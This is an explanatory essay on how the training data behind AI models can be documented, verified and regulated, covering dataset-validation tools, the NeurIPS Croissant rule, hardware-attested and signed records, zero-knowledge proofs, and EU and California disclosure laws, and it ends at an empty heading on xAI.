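Google had already built most of the pieces of an enforced record for TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. TensorFlow Data Validation computes statistics for a dataset and proposes a schema, which an engineer can correct. It then compares new data with the schema and lists anomalies, such as a missing column or an unexpected value. It belongs in the checked grade because the engineer decides whether an anomaly should stop training. In Google's TFX pipelines, the training code can also use the schema to interpret the data, which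 makes the schema an active record in the old sense for column names and types.

ML Metadata stores the lineage by recording each dataset and model as an item, each processing step as an event, and the links between them. An engineer can then trace a model back to the data that went into it. These entries reach the generated grade when the pipeline writes them automatically. They cover only the steps that the pipeline runs, so they omit any edits somebody makes to a file by hand between steps.

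Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, could use information from ML Metadata to fill in parts of a model card, such as performance statistics and the distribution of classes in the data. People still wrote the sections on intended use and ethical considerations. Pushkarna and colleagues later recommended the same combination of generated figures and hand-written explanations for Data Cards.

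Together, the three tools cover four of the six steps reasonably well, all but hashing every file and comparing the hashes before a run. A schema can confirm that each document has a language and a date, but a different million documents with the same columns and similar statistics would also pass. Google designed the validation tool to catch faulty data before it harmed a model, which doesn't depend much on whether the files are exactly the ones on a list.

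### The NeurIPS requirement

A conference can enforce documentation by refusing papers that lack it, without controlling anyone's training system. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a Croissant file with each new dataset submitted to its evaluations and datasets track. The organisers may reject a paper without review if the file is invalid or reviewers can't open the data.

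For 2026 the organisers also required the file to contain a minimum set of responsible AI fields, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. The fields cover the dataset's limitations, biases, personal information, valid uses and social impact, whether it contains synthetic data, which datasets it came from, and how its creators collected and processed it. Reviewers would see a flag on any submission without these fields, and according to NeurIPS, leaving them out may be grounds for rejection.

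Authors can test their file with an online validator. A public copy, *Croissant Validator for NeurIPS*, lists four checks:

- The file is valid JSON, the text format that Croissant uses.
- It follows the Croissant schema.
- It contains all the required responsible AI fields.
- Software can use it to generate records from the data within a reasonable time.

The last check is the most valuable because it tests the description against the data, but it won't work for every dataset. In 2025, NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* allowed authors to leave out the structure inside their files if Croissant could not handle the file types, as long as they still described the dataset and the files themselves.

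The requirement reaches the checked grade for file locations and structure, and for publication it is close to enforced. For limitations and biases, the validator only checks that an answer exists. Reviewers may read the answer and object to it, which makes it better than a datasheet nobody reviews, but it is still written by hand. NeurIPS also lets authors use a field to point to a section of their paper when the format can't express the full answer.

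The two halves of the requirement take very different amounts of work. Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse generate the core fields automatically, so authors who use one of them only have to download a file. This probably makes the descriptions more consistent, but it requires no thought from authors. The platforms do not fill in the responsible AI fields, so authors have to write those themselves. Gebru and colleagues would presumably approve, though they would want authors to consider the questions before collecting the data instead of just before a deadline.

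The effect on quality is hard to judge. The NeurIPS guidelines don't give the number of papers rejected for a bad file, and a rejection count would not show whether the accepted files were accurate. The requirement gives authors a reason to produce a file that loads at submission, but less reason to maintain it afterwards. Neither NeurIPS nor the Croissant specification lists a hash as a required field, although MLCommons' checking software has at times checked for one. If an author replaces the data a year later, the old file may therefore still look valid.

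### Costs and objections

Enforcement will sometimes stop people who have done nothing wrong. Both Hugging Face users wanted ordinary access to a dataset, and an incorrect number blocked them. In a company, the same error could leave expensive computers idle while somebody looks for the person who can correct the record. The simplest remedy is to run the comparison when data enters the corpus and again a day before training, so that the final check rarely fails. The software can be simple. MLCommons' free library *mlcroissant* has a validation command that returns an error code when it finds a mistake in a dataset's description, and a developer's pipeline can halt on that code.

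When a failed check stops a job, either the record or the data could be wrong. Hugging Face suggests that the author probably changed the files, and invites users to start a discussion so that somebody can update the expected values. That is usually sensible, but if 50,000 documents disappeared by accident, changing the number would clear the error and hide the loss. A stricter system would keep the old entry and require the person who changes the record to give a reason.

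In reinforcement learning, a model learns from attempts it makes during training, so a developer can't list that data before the run begins. The system could instead hash each batch as the run produces it, and stop if it can't save the hash. Many models also start from an earlier model. A manifest for the latest stage covers only that stage's data, so it has to include the identifier of the earlier model's manifest, which may belong to another company or may never have existed.

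For an auditor, the most important objection is that the developer controls the whole system. An enforced record protects a careful developer against mistakes, which probably account for most documentation errors, but it offers much less protection against a developer who wants to mislead. Such a developer could train with the check switched off, then hand over the manifest of a cleaner snapshot. Every hash would match its file, and the auditor could not tell from the manifest that the model was trained on different data.

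## The case for signed records that outsiders can check

Software that compares a developer's documentation with its files can catch accidental drift, but it can miss a deliberate misstatement because the developer also controls the files. Suppose the developer of the example corpus knew that 80,000 of its documents came from a website that forbids commercial use. The developer could train on them, delete them and give the auditor a new manifest of the remaining documents.

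Supporters of signed records accept this objection to enforcement. They want to tie the record to the training run with evidence that the developer can't produce alone, or can't produce without training on the stated data. That evidence can come from a chip, an outside organisation that runs the training, a mathematical proof, or a second party that repeats part of the run.

### Why a signature alone is not enough

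A signer creates a digital signature by combining a document with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed that document, and that nobody has changed it since. A developer that signs its manifest can't quietly revise it later or deny having issued it, but the signature doesn't show that the manifest is accurate.

Adding detail doesn't solve this. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger. At each step or at chosen checkpoints, it records which documents the model trained on, how well the model then performed, and a commitment to its weights (the numbers that make up the model). A commitment is a short code that fixes a value without revealing it. Hashes link the entries, so altering an early one breaks the chain after it. An auditor can replay the chain and confirm that it starts from the stated dataset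 and ends at the released model. According to the paper, though, these checks show only that the evidence is intact, not that the training happened as recorded. For example, a developer could leave the 80,000 documents out of every entry from the start.

Publishing the manifest's hash before training prevents the developer from picking a cleaner snapshot afterwards. The developer can still cheat by publishing the hash of a clean dataset and training on another one. To prevent that, a person or system other than the developer has to confirm which dataset the developer trained on.

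### Laminator

Readers of model cards and datasheets have to trust whoever wrote them, as Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) point out in *LAMINATOR*. Their system uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so that even the computer's owner can't interfere with it. The prototype runs on Intel's version, SGX, which calls each isolated area an enclave. To document a training run, it works as follows:

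1. The developer loads a measuring script into the enclave, along with Python and the machine-learning library the script needs. The chip's record of the enclave includes a hash of all this code.
2. The script reads the training data and hashes each file as it loads it, so nobody can swap a file between the check and the training.
3. The script trains the model inside the enclave, following a configuration file.
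4. It hashes the finished model.
5. It writes a fragment of a "property card", which identifies the model, its architecture, its training settings and its training data. The chip signs a statement that contains a hash of this fragment and the hash of the code.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It then looks up the code's hash in a list of approved scripts, which specifies what each script may attest, and merges the fragments into a card in Hugging Face's format.

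The developer in the example could not delete the 80,000 documents and present a manifest that omits them, because the signed hash covers the files the enclave read.

Laminator can also attest other properties. One script measures the make-up of a dataset, such as the proportion of women overall or among people with a given label. Others measure the trained model's accuracy, its fairness across groups and its robustness to inputs designed to fool it. A verifier can combine attestations. If the attestation about the proportion of women and the one about training contain the same data hash, the verifier knows the model was trained on data with that proportion, without seeing the data.

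Another script produces a signed record linking a single answer to the model that gave it. This helps in auditing training data because a developer could train one model in the enclave for the auditor and serve customers a different one. Signing adds roughly 30 to 130 milliseconds per answer. For the smallest model, it took about 40 times as long as producing the answer. Duddu and colleagues suggest signing answers in batches.

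Attestation added only 0.32% to the training time of the smallest model, and 1.4 seconds to a run of nearly 11 hours for the largest, which had 14.7 million parameters (adjustable numbers). But these figures compare training inside the enclave with and without attestation, so they leave out any time added by moving the work there. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor instead of the graphics chips that developers normally use. A model with under two million parameters took 59 hours to learn from 37,500 film reviews.

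The verifier has to trust both the chip maker, which certifies the signing keys, and whoever approves the scripts. Researchers have broken into enclaves, and an attacker who extracted a signing key could produce false attestations. Duddu and colleagues leave that problem to the manufacturers. The chip also attests only to which code ran, so if an approved script counts documents wrongly, the wrong count will still have a valid signature.

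### AIBoMGen

An auditor can rely on an organisation instead of special hardware. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that acts as a "neutral, third party observer". The developer uploads a starting model, a dataset and settings, such as the number of passes over the data. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and computes SHA-256 hashes of the inputs, the trained model, its test results and the logs.

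It then signs two files. One is a record of the training step, in the in-toto format, which lists all inputs and outputs. The other is an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that went into an AI system. Anyone with the platform's public key can check both files, or upload a dataset to see whether its hash matches the one in the record.

Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because a script could fetch extra data or falsify the record. This restriction is essential to the design, but it also rules out most serious work. The prototype offers only two standard kinds of task, on tables and images, in one machine-learning framework.

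Producing the records took just under 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The evidence on tampering is thinner. According to the paper's abstract, the platform "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts". The paper supports this with an analysis of possible attacks and the defence against each, but gives no count of attacks tried and caught. The claim is still plausible for finished files, because any change to a file changes its hash. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept that an attacker could get past these defences by breaking out of the container, stealing the signing key or exploiting a flaw in the platform's interface. Poisoned data, altered to make the model misbehave, also passes if it is in a valid format.

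The harder problem is who would run such a platform. If the developer ran its own copy, it would hold the signing key, and the auditor would again have to trust the developer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the service. Developers would then have to upload their training data to the service, and those who treat their data as a trade secret would surely resist.

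### Listing a dataset and binding it to a model

A developer can write an AIBOM by hand, without a platform like this. SPDX and CycloneDX, two existing standards for listing the parts of ordinary software, now have fields for AI. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how 92 people took part in 82 meetings to extend SPDX. The version released in April 2024 has 20 fields for AI models, five of them required, and 18 for datasets, six of them required. The group deliberately put adoption ahead of completeness, which makes sense for a new standard but means that a valid AIBOM may contain very little.

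How an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) identifies the training data matters more to an auditor than how many fields it has. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, argue that an AIBOM should aim for "binding" instead of "exposure". It should include fixed identifiers, hashes, version details and access conditions, but not the data itself, which may be confidential. An outsider could then confirm which dataset a model used without receiving a copy.

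Their own sample AIBOM, for a model that predicts cancer, gives SHA-256 hashes for the model, the software container and the output, but not for the training data. It identifies that data only as version 5 of a cancer registry, with a reference number, which lists the dataset without binding the record to its exact contents. If someone corrected 300 patient records and kept the same version and reference number, the AIBOM would look exactly the same.

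Adding a hash of the dataset would fix that, but a reader would still have only the signer's word that the hashed data produced the hashed model. Laminator and AIBoMGen solve this problem by having something other than the developer observe the training.

Radanliev and colleagues call AIBOMs "active control artefacts", in contrast to passive compliance records. Their software agents fill in the AIBOM by collecting details before, during and after a job. This cut analysts' time per check from 110 minutes to 41. But the job doesn't get its data from the AIBOM and would run without it, so the record is still passive by the 1980 definition.

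*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the links between the parts of an AI system. Each dataset, piece of training code, configuration and set of weights gets its own signed statement with a hash. Statements about later items refer back to earlier ones, so a reader can trace a deployed system to the datasets behind it. Different organisations can sign different links, so an auditor could at least tell whose statement was false. This suits an industry where one company collects the data, another trains the model and a third deploys it.

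However, no independent party watches the training. Safronov and colleagues state that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean "secure", and that their guarantees depend on honest dataset providers and signers. They compare TAIBOM with model cards and the two standards on four tasks, including detecting tampering and poisoned data, but report no tampering trials or running costs. Hashes reveal poisoning only if it happens after somebody has signed the dataset, so data poisoned earlier can still carry a valid signature. There is also no procedure yet for withdrawing signatures when a dataset turns out to be bad.

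For datasets of about a petabyte (a million gigabytes), they suggest hashing and signing only a sample of the blocks that make up the files. This would weaken the record considerably. If a developer signed a random 1% of the blocks and someone later replaced ten blocks at random, the sample would have about a 90% chance of including none of those ten.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training data, the statement would be roughly "I have a dataset that matches this commitment, and training on it with these settings produces the model that matches that commitment". An auditor can check the proof without trusting a chip maker or a platform, and without seeing the data or the model.

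To make such a proof, the developer first commits to the dataset and the model. It then expresses the training as equations. A simple training step, for example, is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient, which the developer computes from a batch of training examples, indicates how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors. The proof has to show that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the gradient is right for that batch, and that the subtraction is right.

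The proof system combines the equations into polynomials, and the auditor tests these at a random point, because checking every equation would take as long as training the model. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the auditor picks the point from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, a false claim passes one test with a probability of at most about d/2²⁵⁵, which is negligible. Random masking hides the underlying values.

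The auditor's work is therefore small, but the developer has to prove every multiplication in the run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces this burden by covering only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. It uses LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. With LoRA at rank 8 (the rank sets how thin the matrices are), only 65,536 numbers change, or 0.4% as many.

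Their system commits to the data with a Merkle tree. It hashes each example together with its source, licence and processing history, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The developer publishes the root before training. Proving that an example belongs to a dataset of a million takes only about 20 hashes, and the system can do this without revealing which example it is. The system also proves each training step and folds these proofs into a single proof for the whole run.

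In Akgül and colleagues' experiments, proving a training step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. One pass over their larger training set, 200,000 examples in batches of 64, takes about 3,100 steps, so a server making the rank 8 proofs one after another would need about 15 hours. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in under 0.2 seconds. The proved models were slightly worse at predicting text because the proofs require rounded arithmetic. The description of the experiments does not name the base model or give its size, which makes these figures hard to compare with anyone else's.

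Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, also prove LoRA fine-tuning and report experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proofs that cover the training of all a model's weights have only been produced for much smaller models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, published in October, collected figures on the computational overhead of several earlier systems and concluded that proving every training step of a large language model is impractical with current techniques. Their own system avoids the problem by proving how well a finished model performs on texts the auditor chooses, rather than how the developer trained it.

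| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | The training | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment |
| Kaizen (2024) | Image model, 10.1 million | One training step | 15 minutes |
| ZKAudit (2024) | Image model, 3.5 million | One training step | 5.5 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Language model, size not given | One fine-tuning step | 17 to 31 seconds |
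| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language model, 13 billion | Results on the auditor's texts | 2.2 minutes, plus the commitment |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 steps for a model about a thousandth the size of the one in the last row would take over 100 days. The figure in that row adds up separate timings for the parts of the calculation, some estimated from smaller measurements, so a complete proof might take longer.

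Although zkLLMPoT leaves out the training data, it could help an auditor who suspects that a model learned from a particular document. The auditor can ask the developer to prove how well the model predicts that document's text. An unusually good prediction suggests that the model has memorised the text, though the text might also be easy to predict or have appeared in many other places.

### Repeating part of the run

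Checking a sample of the training takes much less computation than a full proof. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), proposes an early version of this approach. The developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, the code and copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier can rerun short segments to check whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. It can also test how well a saved copy fits the batches it supposedly just learned from. Models temporarily fit data unusually well just after training on it, so if the copy shows no sign of this, the transcript is probably false.

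This second test can reveal that the developer listed data it didn't use. It is less useful for finding data the developer used but didn't list, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Repeating a segment of training can reveal this unlisted data, since training without it would usually produce different weights.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking training records in a data centre that both sides trust. The developer would hand over the full training transcript, and the data centre would repeat parts of the run. Individual chips could also save occasional signed hashes of the weights in their memory, so that the developer could not fabricate a training history later. Ideally, the evidence would show that no other plausible transcript leads to the same weights.

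*OVIG* (2026) applies sampling to the case where a customer pays a contractor to train a model. The contractor commits to its saved weights before a random draw decides which parts of the run a committee will repeat, and it gets paid only if every repeated part matches. The committee has to allow a margin of error, presumably because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

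Sampling catches large deceptions reliably but often misses small ones. If a developer falsified a share f of the segments and the verifier repeated k segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one falsified segment is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 10% of the segments falsified, 50 checks would almost certainly catch one. With 1% falsified, 50 checks would catch one only about 40% of the time, and the verifier would need about 300 checks to reach 95%. A developer could therefore hide the 80,000 documents more easily in a few segments than by spreading them through the whole run.

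*OVIG* also requires the customer to publish the dataset. That makes checking simple, and rules the method out for most commercial developers.

### Data the developer won't disclose

Developers often object that their training data is a trade secret, and xAI has taken that objection to court. A commitment offers a compromise because it ties the developer to a particular dataset without publishing it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, in which the developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of a calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that it is correct.

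An auditor could ask, for example, how many documents came from a certain website, or whether the dataset contains an exact copy of a certain book. The developer would have to answer truthfully but would reveal nothing else. This would meet much of the trade-secret objection, but enough narrow questions could still reveal a good deal about how a developer chose its data, so somebody would have to limit what auditors could ask.

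The method works only for questions that software can answer from the data. A search for an exact copy would miss a book with a different header or a few changed words, and an auditor who can't look at the files may not think to ask for near matches. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a public website to which developers stream their training records. The site looks up the hashes of their data in a central collection of known corpora and displays where the matching text came from. This reveals much more to outsiders, but also to competitors. The site can't identify text that isn't in the collection.

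A much simpler arrangement would need no zero-knowledge proof. The developer could publish the hash of its manifest when it trains a model, keep the data, and show the manifest and data to a regulator or court under a confidentiality order if a dispute arises. The regulator or court could then check that the files were the ones the developer had committed to at training time. This would not prove that the model was trained on those files and no others, but it would cost almost nothing and would prevent the developer from substituting other files later.

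### What remains outside the evidence

None of these methods can show that a licence or consent entry is true. In Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the developer's hash covers the licence, and the system proves that training used only examples with permitted licences. It also enforces quotas, such as a limit on medical examples, and Akgül and colleagues report no violations. But the proof depends on labels that somebody assigned, so the wrong licence on the 80,000 documents would pass here too, and a medical record labelled "general" wouldn't count towards the medical limit. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that AIBoMGen could record consent and licensing in "explicit, verifiable fields", but a reader could verify only that nobody had changed the fields since the platform signed them.

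The best available remedy is to have someone else sign the claim. Laminator accepts certificates from outside bodies for facts that software can't measure, such as where data came from. A publisher that licenses its archive to a developer could sign a statement giving the archive's hash and the license terms, and an auditor could check that hash against the one in the training record. This would work for a few hundred large contracts, but hardly for a web crawl with millions of rights holders, most of whom don't know their work is in it.

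The evidence also covers only the observed training run, so a proof of fine-tuning, like a manifest for the latest stage, leaves out the data used to train the earlier model. A developer could train on the 80,000 documents, then fine-tune on clean data and produce a valid proof for the second stage. The same problem arises if another model wrote the training examples, because that model's training data can influence the new model without appearing in the manifest. Vandendriessche and colleagues list automatically linking AIBOMs from different stages as future work.

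### Scale

None of these systems has attested or proved the complete training of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Laminator's largest test used a model with 14.7 million parameters, and AIBoMGen's ran on a single consumer graphics card. The proofs for models with billions of parameters cover fine-tuning or finished models, not the first and largest stage of training, which uses most of the disputed data.

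Hardware attestation seems the most likely to reach that scale because it adds so little overhead. Duddu and colleagues note that newer graphics chips, such as Nvidia's H100, support isolated execution, and they plan to extend Laminator to them. A frontier run uses thousands of such chips at once. Each would have to attest which data it read and which results it received from the others, and the developer would have to combine these statements into one record that rules out any unlisted machine. This looks more like an engineering problem than a theoretical one, but a developer has little reason to pay for solving it unless a customer or a law requires such a record.

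## The case for legal duties to keep records current

Enforced and signed records both depend on a developer who is willing to build them. Supporters of legal duties think the developer's motive matters more than the software. If a regulator can fine a company for a record that is missing, false or out of date, the company will probably make somebody responsible for keeping it current. That person can use any tool that works, such as a manifest, a nightly script or a text editor.

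Liability also covers facts that software can't check. In the example corpus, the wrong licence on 80,000 documents passed every hash comparison, and a secure chip would have signed it too. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. This gives the provider a reason to check where the licence entry came from before sending the file.

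How well this works depends on how much detail the law demands, and on whether anyone compares the answers with the data.

### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act calls developers "providers" and requires them to document training data in three places.

| Record | Who can read it | When the provider must revise it | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Regulators | It must stay up to date, with no set interval | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
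| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model (Article 53(1)(a)) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | It must stay up to date, with no set interval | Since August 2025 |
| Public summary of training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Anyone | Every six months or sooner, if further training changes the answers | Since August 2025 |

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, counts software that scores exams or sorts job applications as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must write the technical documentation before release. Annex IV mentions "datasheets", which must describe the training datasets, their origin, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned the data. Providers can choose their own format, because the annex doesn't prescribe the seven groups of questions that Gebru and colleagues proposed.

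An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties, so the part of the Act that mentions datasheets is not yet binding. Massa, Grech and Scicluna, of the law firm WH Partners, give December 2027 as the new date for various key requirements. The consultancy EY gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and vehicles.

General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, require a separate file covering the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected and filtered them. The provider must give this file to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, when asked. Models released under open licences are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risks, but their providers still have to publish a summary.

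For high-risk systems, Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after release. This helps auditors, but neither Article 11 nor Annex IV expressly requires the provider to keep earlier versions. A provider that overwrote its datasheet after every change to the data would have a current file but might lose its description of the snapshot it trained on.

### Logs of use, not of training

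Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate, but this does not create a duty to keep even a generated record of training data. The log of a system that identifies people from a distance by their faces, for example, must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, and which input produced a match. An investigator could use the log to reconstruct a mistaken identification, but not to find out which photographs the system was trained on.

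No article of the Act requires automatic records of training data. The closest provision, in Annex IV, requires the people responsible to date and sign test reports. A provider can therefore meet all three documentation duties with manually typed text, the lowest of the five grades. An enforced manifest would make a regulator's questions easier to answer, but the law gives providers no explicit credit for using one.

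### When a public summary has to change

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider to publish a summary of its model's training content by the day the model goes on the EU market. If the provider later trains the model on additional data that changes the answers in the summary, it must update the summary at six-month intervals, or sooner if the change is "materially significant". The notice gives no threshold for material significance.

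Suppose a developer releases a model in January and trains it on another 120,000 documents in February. The developer can probably wait until the summer to update its training data summary if the documents come from a new but minor source, but should update it straight away if they are the first private messages the model has been trained on.

This trigger works well for audits because it is tied to training rather than to later changes in the stored dataset. If the developer deletes 50,000 documents after training, the summary should still cover them. The template also has fields for the version, the date of the last update and links to earlier versions, so a reader should be able to see what the developer claimed at each stage. A provider that builds on someone else's model describes only the data it added, names the original model and links to that model's summary if there is one.

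The weakness is that most answers are too general to become outdated. For text, the provider ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens (pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A model's training text could grow from 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, and the provider would still tick the same box. For data licensed from rights holders, the provider states whether it has any agreements and whether they cover text, images, video or audio. It could sign ten more agreements without changing its answer.

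The list of websites is an exception, because almost any large crawl would change it and the duty to update would then require a revision. Providers must name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by amount of content, while small companies may name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers more time to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, with a deadline of 2 August 2027. Providers may leave gaps in these summaries if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must state and justify the gaps. A legal duty can't produce an accurate record once the evidence is gone, which is a good argument for imposing the duty early.

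### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems available to the public there, including free ones, if they came out in 2022 or later. The text is in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), part of an archive of AI laws. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers at least:

1. their sources or owners
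2. how they serve the system's purpose
3. how many data points they contain, which may be a range or an estimate
4. what types of data points these are
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information
9. how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
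10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates

The developer must post this documentation before releasing a new system or a "substantial modification", meaning an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A developer that replaced 200,000 licensed documents with scraped ones and retrained could therefore argue that it owed no new disclosure if the new version performed about the same. A copyright owner would have some reason to disagree, since the owner wants to know about the change in the data.

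Unlike the EU template, the bill does not ask for a version number, a date of last update or links to earlier versions. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, a law firm's briefing, adds that "high-level" has no definition and that the bill contains no compliance mechanism. The state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

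### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's disclosures under both laws show how much the format matters. The table compares the company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

| | GPT-5.5, EU | GPT-6 Astra, EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | v1, 29 July 2026 | v1, 2 September 2026 | No version, and only a relative date |
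| Release in the EU | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | No model named |
| Period of crawling | About 2018 to December 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Data collection since about 2018 |
| Latest date given for data | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 | Collection continues |
| Websites crawled | Broad kinds | Broad kinds | None |

The California page covers all of OpenAI's systems in under 300 words. It gives its last update only as "17 days ago", so a saved copy is hard to date unless whoever saved it noted the day. It gives the size of the data as "trillions of tokens" and names no source. An auditor can't connect any of this information to a particular model or snapshot.

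The EU summaries are better because the template required OpenAI to name a model and fill in dates. Even so, most of their text is identical apart from the model's name. The main differences are the dates and the models OpenAI used to generate synthetic data. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4 for the older model and GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 for the newer one, but it puts "including" before both lists, so they may be incomplete.

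OpenAI changed the stated start of its crawling period from 2018 to 2013 without explanation. The company was founded in 2015, so it can't have crawled anything itself in 2013. It may have acquired somebody else's crawl, or it may have given the dates of the pages instead of the dates they were collected. The template's section on crawling covers only data collected by the provider or on its behalf, and public collections such as Common Crawl belong in another section. Without the underlying manifest, readers can't tell whether the data changed or only its description.

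OpenAI also states that the GPT-6 Astra disclosures apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which may include releases trained on data it has not yet collected. The Commission allows several versions to share a summary only if their answers are identical, and asks the provider to specify each version. OpenAI's wording covers future versions by default, which is convenient for OpenAI but means an auditor cannot tell whether anyone reconsidered the answers for a later release.

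Under user data, OpenAI answers "No" to whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with that model, and "Yes" to whether it used interactions with its other services. Both answers could be correct, since GPT-6 Astra had no public users before its release. OpenAI then says it "may use" conversations in ChatGPT and Codex to train its models, including GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't tell a ChatGPT user whether OpenAI used conversations like theirs.

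Other companies' summaries have similar gaps. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded 38 of the 39 summaries it found, mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had listed the websites it crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl did not specify which dated releases they used. AIAL praised Anthropic and Mistral for publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, which often revealed important differences. It criticised Google for covering a broad family of models in one document, even where the models and their training differ significantly.

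### What enforcement has changed

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under it for the first year. During that year, Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries in the required format. The Commission's power to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). By 7 August, AIAL had found 39 summaries.

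OpenAI's dates fit the same pattern. Its GPT-5.5 summary came 97 days after the model's release and four days before enforcement began. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (OpenAI, 2026) is dated a day later. The summary for GPT-6 Astra, the first of the three models released under the new powers, was ready a day before release. This is the best evidence that liability makes companies produce records. It is weaker evidence that liability makes them accurate or keeps them current, because none of the three summaries has yet reached its first six-month update.

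Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December). Mätzler's firm represents providers and found the Office's earlier approach very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed to a news outlet that week that the new powers had been used for the first time. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply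 with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

These are early steps, and training data is only one of the regulator's concerns. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission has also drafted rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). A developer might then have to defend a 2026 summary in the 2030s, when few of the people who wrote it may still work there, which would be a strong reason to keep the manifest.

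Checking is the weakest part of the system. The AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission states that it will not assess the data work by work or check whether a developer used specific content. Policymakers want disclosures that work like nutrition labels, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). Anyone can have a laboratory test food against its label, but outsiders usually can't obtain the training data to check a disclosure. A developer that leaves out a source risks a large fine but may therefore have only a small chance of being caught.

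### xAI and the trade-secret objection

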